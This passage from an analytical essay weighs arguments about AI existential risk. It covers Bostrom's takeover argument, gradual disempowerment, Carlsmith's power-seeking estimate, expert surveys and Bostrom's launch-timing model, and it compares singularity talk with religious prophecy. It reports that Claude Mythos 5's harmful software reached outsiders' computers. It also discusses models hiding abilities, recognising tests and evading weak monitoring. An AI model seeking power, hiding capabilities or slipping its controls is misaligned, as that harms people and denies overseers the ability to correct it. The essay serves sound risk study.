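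His objection to general intelligence is partly about words, and the factual part has aged badly. A single model can now write software, break into computer systems and carry out parts of a research project. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model completed some that had defeated every public model METR had previously tested. Richards and colleagues wrote in 2023 that AI systems were easily fooled and prone to basic errors of logic. That also doesn't describe the best models of 2026 well, though METR still saw Mythos 5 misread subtle instructions and make poor choices about what to measure.

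Even a machine that is worse than people at some things could cause serious trouble if its owners connected it to enough important decisions, as Sienicki and Sienicki argue.

The charge of anthropomorphism is fair to many films and newspaper articles, and to some researchers, but not to Bostrom, who gives the machine a reason to survive that doesn't depend on fear of death. Mueller also played down reports of disobedient AI as products of experiments. That view is now out of date, because Claude Mythos 5's harmful software reached outsiders' computers. He could still reply that the episode began as an experiment and resulted from a badly set-up test combined with badly designed training, both of which engineers can correct.

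Mueller's objection to omnipotence is the best of the three, and nothing in 2026 has weakened it. Better reasoning doesn't produce electricity, and it doesn't by itself give anyone the legal authority to command an army or empty a bank. People still mine the ore, staff the chip factories and repair the power lines. Courts, regulators and rival firms can also get in the way. But Bostrom's argument doesn't require unlimited power. A machine needs only more power than the people trying to stop it. It can gain some of that power from people who find it useful, and institutions can obstruct it only while the people in them want to.

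### Losing control without a takeover

Some researchers think the danger to look for is a gradual loss of human control, not a sudden takeover. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) describes two such accounts and criticises both.

Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a scenario they call gradual disempowerment. AI systems first replace people in most jobs and then in decisions about the economy. They also produce more and more of the culture people see. Governments come to rely on them for administration and end up running efficiently with little need for voters. No machine has to plan any of this. Institutions serve people partly because they need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and that need shrinks as AI takes over the work.

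The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh describes a build-up of smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance, attacks on computer networks and economic disruption. Society could survive any one of these, but together they weaken its ability to recover, until a shock it could once have absorbed causes irreversible collapse.

These accounts avoid several of the objections to Bostrom because they don't require an intelligence explosion, a decisive strategic advantage or a machine with a secret goal. They also reverse the checkpoints argument. The economy would become fully automated through thousands of firms each deciding to automate one more task to save money, rather than through a single decision about the fate of humanity. Most of the firms' decisions would be sensible on their own.

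Jedlička objects that people in these stories hardly react. Both accounts include feedback that makes matters worse, such as lost jobs weakening workers' influence, but omit feedback that would slow the process. In reality, people who expected to lose their work or their vote would organise, strike, sue and elect different politicians. They might act well before AI had done what they feared, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička calls the resulting upheaval a "social singularity", a break in society caused by the expectation of powerful AI rather than by the AI itself.

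He is right that a forecast without politics is incomplete, and his criticism gives reason to think people are less likely to lose power without resisting. But resistance might not succeed. Strikes and tax revolts work because employers need workers and governments need money. If AI removes those needs, people have to use their influence while they still have it. Gradual loss of control would also count as an existential catastrophe only if it became permanent, and neither a high rate of automation nor heavy dependence on AI would be enough to show that.

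### Why the risk was low in July 2026

In an August 2026 report, Anthropic argues that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. The company thinks its models are unlikely to have strong abilities they have managed to hide, and very unlikely to have severe hidden faults that affect their behaviour everywhere. If such faults did exist, it thinks its safeguards would be "somewhat likely" to prevent catastrophic harm. It acknowledges, among other limitations, that dangerous abilities might appear suddenly as models grow and that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes.

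In October, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less trust in Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and called its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public also led them to think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

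The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and lacked the wider access METR had for its November study of research speed. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

The finding partly supports both sides. Critics who say that present systems cannot take over the world are probably right. But a machine that is safe because it is weak stops being safe when it becomes stronger, which is when Bostrom thinks the danger begins. In June, METR judged that Claude Mythos 5 probably could not reliably carry out advanced research projects lasting several weeks on its own. METR could not establish the upper limit of the model's abilities with its 38 tasks, and said it would need to develop more hard tasks.

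## How are the probability and the stakes of AI catastrophe calculated?

METR's judgement that catastrophic risk was low in July 2026 concerned models that already existed. The risk from later, stronger models can't be calculated from past cases, because there are none. Researchers instead guess the likelihood of each step towards a catastrophe, or ask experts for an overall probability. The results range from well under 1 per cent to more than 70 per cent. The stakes depend mostly on whether people who do not yet exist count morally as much as people alive now. Bostrom has answered this question both ways in different papers, and his advice changes greatly with the answer.

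### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known step-by-step estimate is in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, then an analyst at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. He estimated the probability that AI systems would permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He gave each of six premises a probability, assuming each time that the earlier premises were true, and multiplied them.

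| Premise | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build, at a feasible cost, AI that plans, understands power and beats the best humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive to use | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some systems in use seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
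| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The two 40 per cent figures lower the result most. Carlsmith thought that training against visible power-seeking might help a lot, and that ordinary testing would expose many faults unless a system was actively hiding them. He also thought that people might recover from a trillion dollars of damage, which is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina but still very far from losing everything.

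In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent, and he still put the chance in double digits in a November 2025 post, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. AI has advanced so quickly since 2021 that a reader today might treat the first two premises as certain. If the other four probabilities stay the same, the product of all six is then 9.9 per cent.

### Does a long chain understate the risk?

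Multiplying the probabilities of many premises usually gives a small number. Someone who is reluctant to give any premise more than 80 per cent will get at most about 26 per cent from six premises and about 1 per cent from twenty.

Yudkowsky calls this the multiple-stage fallacy. His example is the forecaster Nate Silver, who in 2015 gave Donald Trump about a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination by multiplying together a 50 per cent chance of surviving each of six stages. Trump won the nomination. A candidate strong enough to survive the first three stages was probably strong enough to survive the rest, so the later probabilities should have been much higher. The same could be true of AI. If power-seeking systems had already done a trillion dollars of damage, safety methods and governments would both have failed badly, and it's hard to judge in advance how likely they would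 be to fail again.

A single chain also leaves out other routes to the same disaster. If there were five independent routes with a 5 per cent chance each, the chance that at least one happened would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent. Carlsmith accepts this and describes his result as a lower bound. But he would add only a percentage point or two for power-seeking that doesn't fit his premises, and he says he would be far less worried if one of the premises turned out false.

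Nate Soares of MIRI reversed the argument, holding that many things must go right for humanity to survive. If six things must go right and each is 80 per cent likely, multiplying the probabilities gives a 26 per cent chance of survival and therefore a 74 per cent chance of catastrophe. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5 per cent but called that number "much too low". He assigned his own three premises probabilities of 85, 95 and 95 per cent, which multiply to about 77 per cent.

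Carlsmith tried to guard against the problem by restating his argument with only three premises, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, which again gives about 5 per cent. The match is only weakly reassuring, because he chose the new numbers to be consistent with the old ones. But an expert who gives a single figure without working through the steps can easily forget how many things have to happen.

### The inputs are guesses

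The opposite complaint is that this arithmetic is no better than the guesses that go into it. Carlsmith would largely agree. He got a probability of about 1 per cent when he used low guesses for every premise, and about 40 per cent when he used high ones. His central estimate moved between 1 and 10 per cent, depending partly on his mood. He also worried that most of his friends and colleagues had chosen to work on this risk, and that very specific pictures of the future generally turn out wrong.

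Other people's estimates vary far more. According to *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, reviewers who used Carlsmith's framework arrived at estimates that differed by a factor of about a million. With that much variation, the framework can't be used to establish how large the risk is, but it can help two people find out where they disagree. Carlsmith and Soares, for example, disagree largely about how hard it is to make a powerful system safe.

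### What experts say when asked

The most widely quoted survey figure is a median of 5 per cent, from the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI. The research group AI Impacts wrote to about 20,000 people who had published at leading AI venues, and 2,778 took part. One version of its question asked how likely future AI advances were to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the 1,321 researchers in the results for this version gave a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent. The mean is so much higher because a minority gave very large numbers.

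Only 15 per cent of those invited took part, so critics suspected that researchers worried about AI were more likely to respond. AI Impacts' *FAQ* has a good reply. The invitation did not mention risk, and almost everyone who started the survey finished it. Researchers who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines also gave a median of 5 per cent, the same as the whole group. This counts against the suspicion of bias, but it also means that the typical answer probably owes little to expertise.

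The wording of the questions may also matter. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, read them and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many were written from the perspective of an "AI-doomer". Wording did affect other answers in the survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that the median date for machines matching people differed by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about automating all labour or doing most professions as well as a typical human. The medians for the extinction questions varied less, at 5 or 10 per cent, but every version mentioned extinction.

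O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers. According to Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, they asked, "What worries you most about AI?" without suggesting an answer. About 3 per cent named existential risk, though AI Impacts notes that the response rate was only 4 per cent. In any case, the two surveys don't conflict, since somebody can think extinction has a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which they can already see.

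The newest expert figures come from a panel that answered in May and June 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the chance that AI directly causes a catastrophe in which more than a tenth of the world's population dies within five years. The median expert gave these answers:

| By the end of | If AI progresses slowly to 2030 | If it progresses rapidly |
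|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

"Rapidly" here means that AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks by 2030. In that case the same experts put the chance of a catastrophe this large from any cause at 15 per cent by 2100, so they expect AI to account for most of the danger. These figures can't be compared directly with the 5 per cent from 2023. They cover the loss of 800 million people, which is far short of extinction, and exclude a future in which machines took all power without killing anyone.

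Definitions are an even bigger problem in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which collected judgements from 272 experts over three rounds. The experts thought that, if nothing changes, 18 of 24 AI risks each have more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030. With practical safety measures, the number fell to five. But a "catastrophic" outcome could be a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, and Hurricane Katrina meets the financial threshold. The results therefore aren't evidence about the end of humanity, though they sound far more alarming than those of the other surveys. Neil Thompson, one of the researchers, is still right to say, in the University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026), that nuclear power and aviation would not tolerate risks at that level.

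The answer depends on who is asked as well as on the question. Attendees at a public Harvard event on AI and existential risk gave an average of 50.5 per cent before it began. Among researchers at the leading laboratories, *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) lists Evan Hubinger of Anthropic at more than 10 per cent within a decade, Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, at about 50 per cent, and Marcus Williams of OpenAI at a reported 70 per cent within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports the answers of 241 AI models to the 2023 question, but these add little because the models learned from human writing in which such numbers are common.

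### Is "probability of doom" the wrong question?

Williams's figure is conditional, and the physicist Michael Nielsen thinks such conditions are what matter most. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence* (Nielsen, 2023), he calls a single "probability of doom" badly misleading, because people's choices can make catastrophe almost inevitable or extremely unlikely. The phrase began to annoy him when he kept hearing staff at AI companies use it fatalistically, as if their own decisions didn't affect the result. He thinks it is mainly useful as marketing, because people stop and listen when a respected person gives a very high or low number.

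Nielsen takes the danger very seriously, but he does not think better research would soon settle the probability of catastrophe. In physics, evidence forced people to accept ideas they had found absurd, such as time running at different rates for different observers. He sees few people change their minds about AI this way. He thinks the arguments on both sides are weak because the problem is so hard, so people tend to go along with their friends.

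He is right about a probability given without conditions. But a doctor can tell a smoker the chance of dying within ten years without implying that the smoker has no choice, if the doctor also gives the chance for someone who quits. The Forecasting Research Institute's two scenarios go partway by varying the speed of AI progress, but they leave each forecaster to guess how governments would respond. Some forecasters expected smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before a very large one could happen and others did not, so a large part of their disagreement about AI was about politics.

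### Bostrom's count of future lives

Even a small probability can matter if the loss is large enough. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom tried to show how large it is. Suppose that the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living for a hundred years. The number of future lives is then

10⁹ years × 10⁹ people ÷ 100 years = 10¹⁶ lives.

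If someone reduces the risk of losing these 10¹⁶ lives by one millionth of one percentage point (10⁻⁸), the expected gain is 10⁻⁸ × 10¹⁶, or a hundred million lives. This matches Bostrom's published figure, which Thorstad quotes in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*.

The inputs to Bostrom's larger calculation give a result ten billion times larger than the one he published. He estimated that if people spread through space and most future minds run on computers, there could be at least 10⁵⁴ years of life, or 10⁵² lives of ordinary length. He gave this estimate only a 1 per cent chance of being right, which reduces the expected number of lives to 10⁵⁰. Multiplying that by a reduction in risk of "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point", or 10⁻²⁰, gives 10³⁰ lives. Bostrom wrote that the reduction was worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion lives,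 which is only 10²⁰.

The slip makes no difference to his argument, since either number is far larger than the eight billion people now alive. This makes many readers uneasy, because an argument whose conclusion stays the same when a figure is off by a factor of ten billion in either direction depends almost entirely on its assumptions and very little on its data.

Bostrom assumes that creating a life later counts as much as saving one today. This assumption is the main support for longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority, or the main one. Many philosophers reject the assumption because a person who is never born cannot lose anything, and critics add that the calculation makes living people look negligible. Bostrom also assumes that one should multiply value by probability however extreme both become, and that a reduction in risk lasts.

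### Should tiny probabilities rule our choices?

Bostrom's *Pascal's Mugging* (2009) illustrates how multiplying probabilities by stakes can go wrong. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to use magic to give him a thousand quadrillion extra days of happy life in return. Pascal thinks the mugger is almost certainly lying. But the mugger can always name a reward large enough to make up for the doubt, so if Pascal simply multiplies, he has to hand over the wallet.

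With 10¹⁶ lives at stake, an action that has one chance in 10¹⁵ of preventing extinction saves ten lives in expectation, which is more than rescuing nine people from a burning house. But nobody can tell a chance of one in 10¹⁵ from one in 10¹⁸, and it's hard to know even whether such an action would lower the risk or raise it. A campaign to slow AI down, for example, might move the work to less careful developers, and a tiny increase in the chance of extinction would be multiplied by the same 10¹⁶ lives.

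One response is to ignore any probability below some threshold. But if a million people could each lower a risk by one part in a billion, they could each do nothing under this rule, even though together they could lower the risk by a tenth of a percentage point. Philosophers have not found a rule that avoids both kinds of absurdity.

The objection does not remove concern about AI, because believers generally don't think the risk is tiny. If Carlsmith's original estimate of 5 per cent were right, AI would be a greater danger than most things governments prepare for, even without counting future generations. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save about 80 million present lives on average. The objection does rule out the further claim that any action with any conceivable effect on extinction must come before everything else.

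### If every century is dangerous

Thorstad makes a different objection, which works even if future lives count in full. He argues that a high existential risk can be a reason to think that reducing it is not enormously valuable, whereas people who believe the risk is high usually draw the opposite conclusion.

Suppose the risk of extinction is the same every century, *r*. If humanity survives this century, it can expect to last 1/*r* centuries, counting this one. At a risk of 10 per cent per century, that is ten centuries. Preventing extinction now therefore saves ten centuries of life on average, rather than the ten million in Bostrom's calculation, because something else will probably kill everybody later.

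If *v* is the number of lives in a century and *δ* is the cut in this century's risk, the gain is

*δ* × *v* ÷ *r*.

If each century contains a billion lives and this century's risk is cut by 10⁻⁸, as Bostrom assumes, the gain is 100 lives when the risk is 10 per cent per century and 1,000 lives when it is 1 per cent. Bostrom's own figure was a hundred million lives. Making this century slightly safer is therefore worth less to someone who thinks every century is more dangerous. Eliminating this century's risk altogether gives *δ* = *r*, and the gain is then one century's worth of lives, whatever the risk was.

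Bostrom gets his much larger figure by reducing the total risk over the whole billion years. For humanity to have even a one in a hundred million chance of lasting that long, the average risk per century must be below about two in a million.

Longtermists can reply that the risk won't stay the same. Perhaps humanity is in an unusually dangerous period, and the risk will fall almost to zero once people have spread through space or learned to manage their technology. If it fell to one in a million per century after this one, Bostrom's tiny reduction in risk would again be worth about ten million lives. But the fall has to be extremely large and last for an extremely long time, and longtermists need a separate argument that it will.

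Believers in superintelligence argue that a friendly one could protect humanity against nearly everything else. If so, the astronomical stakes depend as much on the hope of that protection as on the fear of catastrophe. Someone who expects AI to be one more dangerous technology, with others to follow, has much less reason to accept Bostrom's number.

### When to launch a superintelligence

*Superintelligence* ends by calling the reduction of existential risk "our principal moral priority", at least from an impersonal point of view, which gives weight to everyone who might ever live. In his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom instead takes a person-affecting view and asks which launch date for superintelligence would give people now alive the longest lives on average.

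The simplest model, with its limit of 97 per cent, compares launching at once with never launching and ignores the dates in between. Waiting gives researchers time to make the system safer, but people go on dying while they wait. If *p* is the risk of killing everyone at first, *k* is the rate at which safety work reduces it, and *m*₀ and *m*₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, the best delay is

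*t* = (1 ÷ *k*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *k*) ÷ (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if this comes out negative. Bostrom keeps the life expectancies of the simplest model, so *m*₀ is 1/40 and *m*₁ is 1/1,400. His formula gives these delays, in years:

| Risk at first | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| 20% | 0 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| 50% | 0 | 9.4 | 3.9 | 1.7 |
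| 80% | 14.3 | 13.8 | 4.6 | 1.9 |

Each yearly fall is a proportion of the remaining risk, so a 10 per cent fall takes a risk of 50 per cent to 45 per cent. Delays are short when safety improves very fast, because the work is soon finished, and often when it improves very slowly, because waiting achieves little. Delays are long when a high starting risk is combined with fairly slow progress. Launching is still far from safe. With a fall of 10 per cent a year, any delay in the table ends when the risk reaches about 19 per cent, because after that the ordinary deaths during another year of waiting outweigh the gain in safety.

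Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest just after a capable system exists, when researchers can study the system itself, so he recommends waiting until then to pause. In many versions of his calculation, the pause lasts months or a few years. Caring less about the distant future usually lengthens the wait, but can shorten it if life after the launch would be much better than life now. Risk aversion lengthens the wait somewhat.

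Even among people alive today, the best date depends on how long they have left to live. If we put other life expectancies into the formula, with a risk that starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, a person with 60 years left should want to wait almost 13 years, and a person with 10 years left about four months. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst off favours an earlier date, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose. He rejects the view that about seventy years makes a full life, which would favour the young and a much longer delay, arguing that old age would no longer bring illness and decline.

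Bostrom does not present the paper as a policy proposal. It leaves out future generations and what he calls "arcane" matters, such as whether digital minds have moral status. He also lists many ways a pause could go wrong. It might come too early and discredit later ones, push the work into military programmes, or become a permanent ban. He is most comfortable with a pause in which the leading developer uses part of its lead to take extra precautions, because such a pause ends automatically when a competitor catches up. He worries more about an international prohibition, because effective enforcement could become oppressive and might never end.

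Counting future generations makes the best delay much longer. With a 50 per cent starting risk that falls by 10 per cent a year, the best delay was 9.4 years. If the aim is instead to preserve a future of a billion years, each year of delay loses only a billionth of it, and the best delay becomes about 170 years. Other existential dangers during the wait would shorten it. For example, a 0.1 per cent chance each year of extinction from another cause reduces it to about 38 years. These figures assume that safety work never slows down, which is unlikely, but they use the same AI and the same risk as before. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of more than ten million years, which is 1 per cent of a billion.

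The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström admires much of Bostrom's earlier work but was appalled by the new paper. In *Full speed ahead*, he reads it as a case for accelerating AI and calls that position abhorrent in the present circumstances. Bostrom has replied to another critic that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He regards it as one voice in a "moral parliament", where several ethical views each carry some weight. Bostrom says he had also meant to work out the best timing for future generations, but put that off to keep the paper from growing even longer and might never get to it.

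## Does the singularity story follow the pattern of religious prophecy?

A choice between human extinction and 1,400 years of healthy life will remind many readers of hell and heaven. The resemblance is fairly close in Kurzweil's version of the singularity, in which technology frees people from death within a few decades. It is weaker in *Superintelligence*, where Bostrom promises no rescue and names no date. Believers and sceptics have both made some bad forecasts, but a belief can resemble a religious one and still be true, so it makes more sense to check each forecast than to dismiss them all because they sound religious.

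### Geraci's comparison

Robert Geraci, an American scholar of religion, has made the most detailed comparison. In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three main elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief: alienation in the present world, a longing for a heavenly new one, and the hope of living there in purified bodies. In a book with the same main title, Geraci (2010) found this pattern in popular works on robotics and AI, especially those of Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec.

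The ancient texts, including the Book of Revelation and 1 Enoch, date from a time when Greeks and then Romans ruled Israel. 1 Enoch includes the complaint "We hoped to be the head and have become the tail". Believers expected God to intervene soon, defeat evil and give the faithful glorious bodies that would never die. In the modern version, as Geraci (2010) explains in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, the limits of the human body take the place of evil, and technological evolution takes the place of God. People escape death by uploading, or copying their minds into computers. Nearly all these modern writers reject the Jewish and Christian God, but Geraci thinks they draw on the religious themes around them in Western culture.

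| Feature | Ancient apocalypses | Kurzweil | Bostrom's *Superintelligence* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Troubled present | Evil rules and the faithful suffer | Bodies are frail and brains are slow | Not part of the argument |
| Imminent break | God will soon intervene | Before about 2050, through accelerating technology | Possible and perhaps very fast, but undated |
| Perfected new world | A kingdom without evil | Intelligence spreads through the universe | Possible, if people can make the machine safe |
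| Transformed bodies | Glorious and immortal | Enhanced or uploaded | Not part of the argument |

Kurzweil's account most closely fits the pattern of religious prophecy in what it promises about bodies. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) calls our present bodies "version 1.0" and promises that "our mortality will be in our own hands". He says that people will live as long as they want, which isn't quite the same as living for ever. He also expects a break before the middle of this century, when change will be so fast that it will seem to "rupture the fabric of human history", though only to people who have not enhanced their brains. The growth stays finite, so his break is a very steep part of a curve and not an intervention from outside.

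Other features fit less well. Kurzweil describes the Singularity as "neither utopian nor dystopian" and gives a chapter to its dangers, though he also expects the "dumb" matter of the universe to become intelligent. He complains about biology but does not seem to think that evil rules the world. His parents had fled the Holocaust, and he says his family's religion was "veneration for human creativity and the power of ideas". The judgement of the wicked, which is important in the ancient texts, is missing.

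Kurzweil rejects the comparison. *Ray Kurzweil* (2008), a report from a conference on the singularity, quotes him as saying that the idea "did not start from religion" but came from more than thirty years of research into technology trends. He admitted that some of it looks similar. Even if he is right about how he reached the idea, Geraci may be right about why it found an audience in the West. Geraci contrasts the West with Japan, where Shinto priests often performed rituals when factories introduced robots. In Shinto, a spiritual power can be present in man-made objects as well as in people and trees, and Geraci thinks this helps the Japanese welcome robots into ordinary life without expecting salvation from them. The contrast is suggestive, but Japan and the West differ in many other ways.

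The religious promises also seem to matter more to enthusiasts than to engineers. In a survey of robotics hobbyists, Geraci found that 30 per cent had read at least one book of this kind. But when he visited the Robotics Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec had worked, many people told him they had never discussed such claims.

Bostrom's argument fits the pattern poorly by Geraci's own distinction. In an extract from a later book, *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, he separates apocalyptic stories, in which a better world follows the end of this one, from merely eschatological ones, which stop there. He puts most Hollywood disaster films in the second group. Bostrom's paperclip scenario also belongs in that group, since nothing good follows it.

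Bostrom's book describes a paradise but doesn't promise it. He writes that if a single tear of joy represented all the happiness in one future life, the tears from all the possible lives would fill the Earth's oceans every second for a hundred billion billion millennia. He adds that we must make sure they really are tears of joy, and people might fail to do so. His account is closer to the story of Jonah than to the Book of Revelation. Jonah warned the city of Nineveh that it would fall, but its people changed their ways and the city survived.

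### Hope and fear among believers

The anthropologist Beth Singler studied people who expect advanced AI to change human life. She attended a two-day transhumanist conference in Britain with about sixty people, most of them young white men studying philosophy or science. One speaker urged them to go beyond journal articles and act on "phasing out suffering", partly by altering human beings to be happier from birth. When Singler suggested that the group's search for an ultimate rule of ethics sounded rather like talk about God, members strongly denied it. She calls their outlook existential hope, but sees anxiety behind it, because people who long for a world without suffering are unhappy with this one.

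Her other case was LessWrong, the online forum Yudkowsky founded. In 2010 a member called Roko argued that a future superintelligence devoted to human welfare might punish anyone who had known it was possible but had not helped to build it. It might recreate dead people in a simulation and torture them for ever. Since only people who had heard of the idea would be at risk, the idea became known as Roko's Basilisk, after a mythical creature that kills anyone who sees it. Yudkowsky banned the topic, saying that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers.

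Some members noticed the resemblance to the hell they had heard about in Sunday school. In the forum's 2016 survey, 84 per cent of respondents held no religious views, but only 30 per cent came from families without religion. This gives some support to Geraci's view that people can absorb religious patterns and keep them after they stop believing.

The same event could inspire hope or fear. During the conference, AlphaGo was beating Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Someone who watched the match online wrote, "NOW I'm scared," but a speaker at the conference was pleased because he had won a bet about when it would happen.

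These cases show that hope and anxiety can go together, but one weekend and one notorious discussion can't show how common either feeling is. The Basilisk is weak evidence about people who accept Bostrom's argument, because that argument doesn't require a machine that punishes the dead. Yudkowsky also tried to suppress the idea, unlike a preacher who wants people to hear his threats of hell.

### Hui, Lanier and Cegłowski

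In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines*, the philosopher Yuk Hui (2023) thinks that talk of the end times hides what is new about AI. He starts from an older dispute about progress. In 1949 Karl Löwith argued that modern theories of history were Christian hopes in secular form. Hans Blumenberg replied in the 1960s that this overlooked what was new in modern thought, and Hui's complaint about AI is similar.

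Hui sees recursion as the new element, in which a machine feeds the results of its work back into the way it operates. A learning machine can use its errors to improve, while a mechanical watch stops if one gear breaks. Hui thinks that critics who dismiss AI as blind rule-following still picture something like a watch. He calls the singularity a "myth" and argues that optimists and pessimists both imagine an apocalyptic end because they see machines as imitations of people. He would rather treat machines as prostheses, which extend what their users can do.

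Hui's account of recursion is helpful, but it doesn't show that the singularity is a myth. Good's intelligence explosion is also a feedback loop, so someone who takes recursion seriously has reason to ask how far that loop can go.

Lanier (2014) is more concerned with the harm that the story does. In *The Myth Of AI*, he objects to the mythology around the algorithms, in which an end of days brings a being with supreme power, but not to the algorithms themselves, some of which he helped to develop. Translation programs, for instance, depended on fresh examples from millions of human translators, who received no pay for them. Presenting the program as an intelligent creature hid their work. Lanier compares this to telling labourers that they are building a pyramid for a god when it is really for an elite.

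Lanier also thinks the mythology draws attention away from physical dangers. Suppose anyone can cheaply print small drones that kill people. The drones do the killing whether teenagers, terrorists or an AI system sends them out, so he would control the drones and worry less about who or what directs them. He is right that such controls would help in every case, but who or what directs the drones still matters. The police can arrest teenagers, whereas a superintelligence without drones might find a weapon that nobody had thought to control.

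In a 2016 talk, Cegłowski asks his audience to imagine strangers in odd robes who say that a UFO will arrive in two years. You can take what he calls the inside view and examine their reasons, which you may find you can't refute. Or you can take the outside view, notice the robes and the remote compound, and conclude that this is a cult. He finds similar warning signs in AI risk: a godlike machine, a promise of immortality, a demand to act now and a need for money. He suggests that very clever people may be especially vulnerable to such arguments because they follow a chain of reasoning wherever it leads.

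The outside view is a sensible defence for someone who can't judge the argument, but Cegłowski's own opening example shows its limits. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists asked whether the explosion might set the whole atmosphere on fire. The idea sounded apocalyptic, but they did the calculation anyway and found a satisfactory margin of safety. Cegłowski points out that they understood the relevant physics, whereas nobody understands minds nearly so well. That gap in understanding is a good reason to be uncertain about superintelligence, but it doesn't justify confidence that superintelligence is harmless.

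### Does a religious pattern count against a claim?

In *The AI Apocalypse*, Ruby Thelot (2026) finds the same six stages in religious prophecy and in AI stories: a spoiled world, a prophecy, a time of trials, a threat to human survival, an intervention and a utopia. Thelot concludes that the warnings are mainly interesting for the old, buried fears they reveal, and that policymakers need not worry much about the warnings themselves.

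Dismissing a danger because it fits the pattern of religious prophecy would also have led governments to ignore nuclear weapons. Cole-Turner (2012), in *The Singularity and the Rapture*, compares Kurzweil with Hal Lindsey, an American evangelical who wrote a hugely popular account of the end times. In 1970 Lindsey read the "fire and brimstone" of ancient prophecy as a description of nuclear war, which would come before Christ's return and a thousand years of peace. His story had all the apocalyptic features, but nuclear missiles did exist. One of Thelot's examples of a secular rescue is a team of scientists who divert an asteroid at the last second. A real asteroid on course for the Earth would still need to be diverted, even though it would fit the pattern.

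The resemblance to religious prophecy is evidence against a warning only if false warnings share it more often than true ones. Suppose that nine in ten false warnings about the end of humanity sound apocalyptic, and six in ten true ones do. Someone who thought a warning 10 per cent likely to be true should lower that to about 7 per cent after noticing that it sounds apocalyptic. These numbers are invented, but the real effect is probably small too, because it is hard to warn that everybody may die without sounding apocalyptic.

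Thelot also mentions a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of apocalyptic events. Their failure is a good reason to distrust dates worked out from scripture, but it is weaker evidence against forecasts made in other ways. No such list could ever include a correct prediction of human extinction.

Some of the religious language comes from people who write about the debate. Fauria (2025), in *AI apocalypse?*, describes Geoffrey Hinton as "like a modern-day prophet", and Religion News Service's *Building God, Fearing Doom* (2026) asks whether AI will bring "something closer to the end times". Comparing Hinton to a prophet does not make his reasons for concern any stronger or weaker.

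### Testing the forecasts

A likeness to religion matters more when it shows that people are protecting a belief from evidence. They may make the belief untestable, change a predicted date after it passes, or treat doubt as a moral fault. Lindsey's book suggests how this can happen. He calculated that the end could come within about forty years of Israel's founding in 1948, and he blamed "blindness" for the Jews' failure to see Jesus in their own scriptures. Cole-Turner notes that when such a date passes, believers may keep the faith and revise the prediction.

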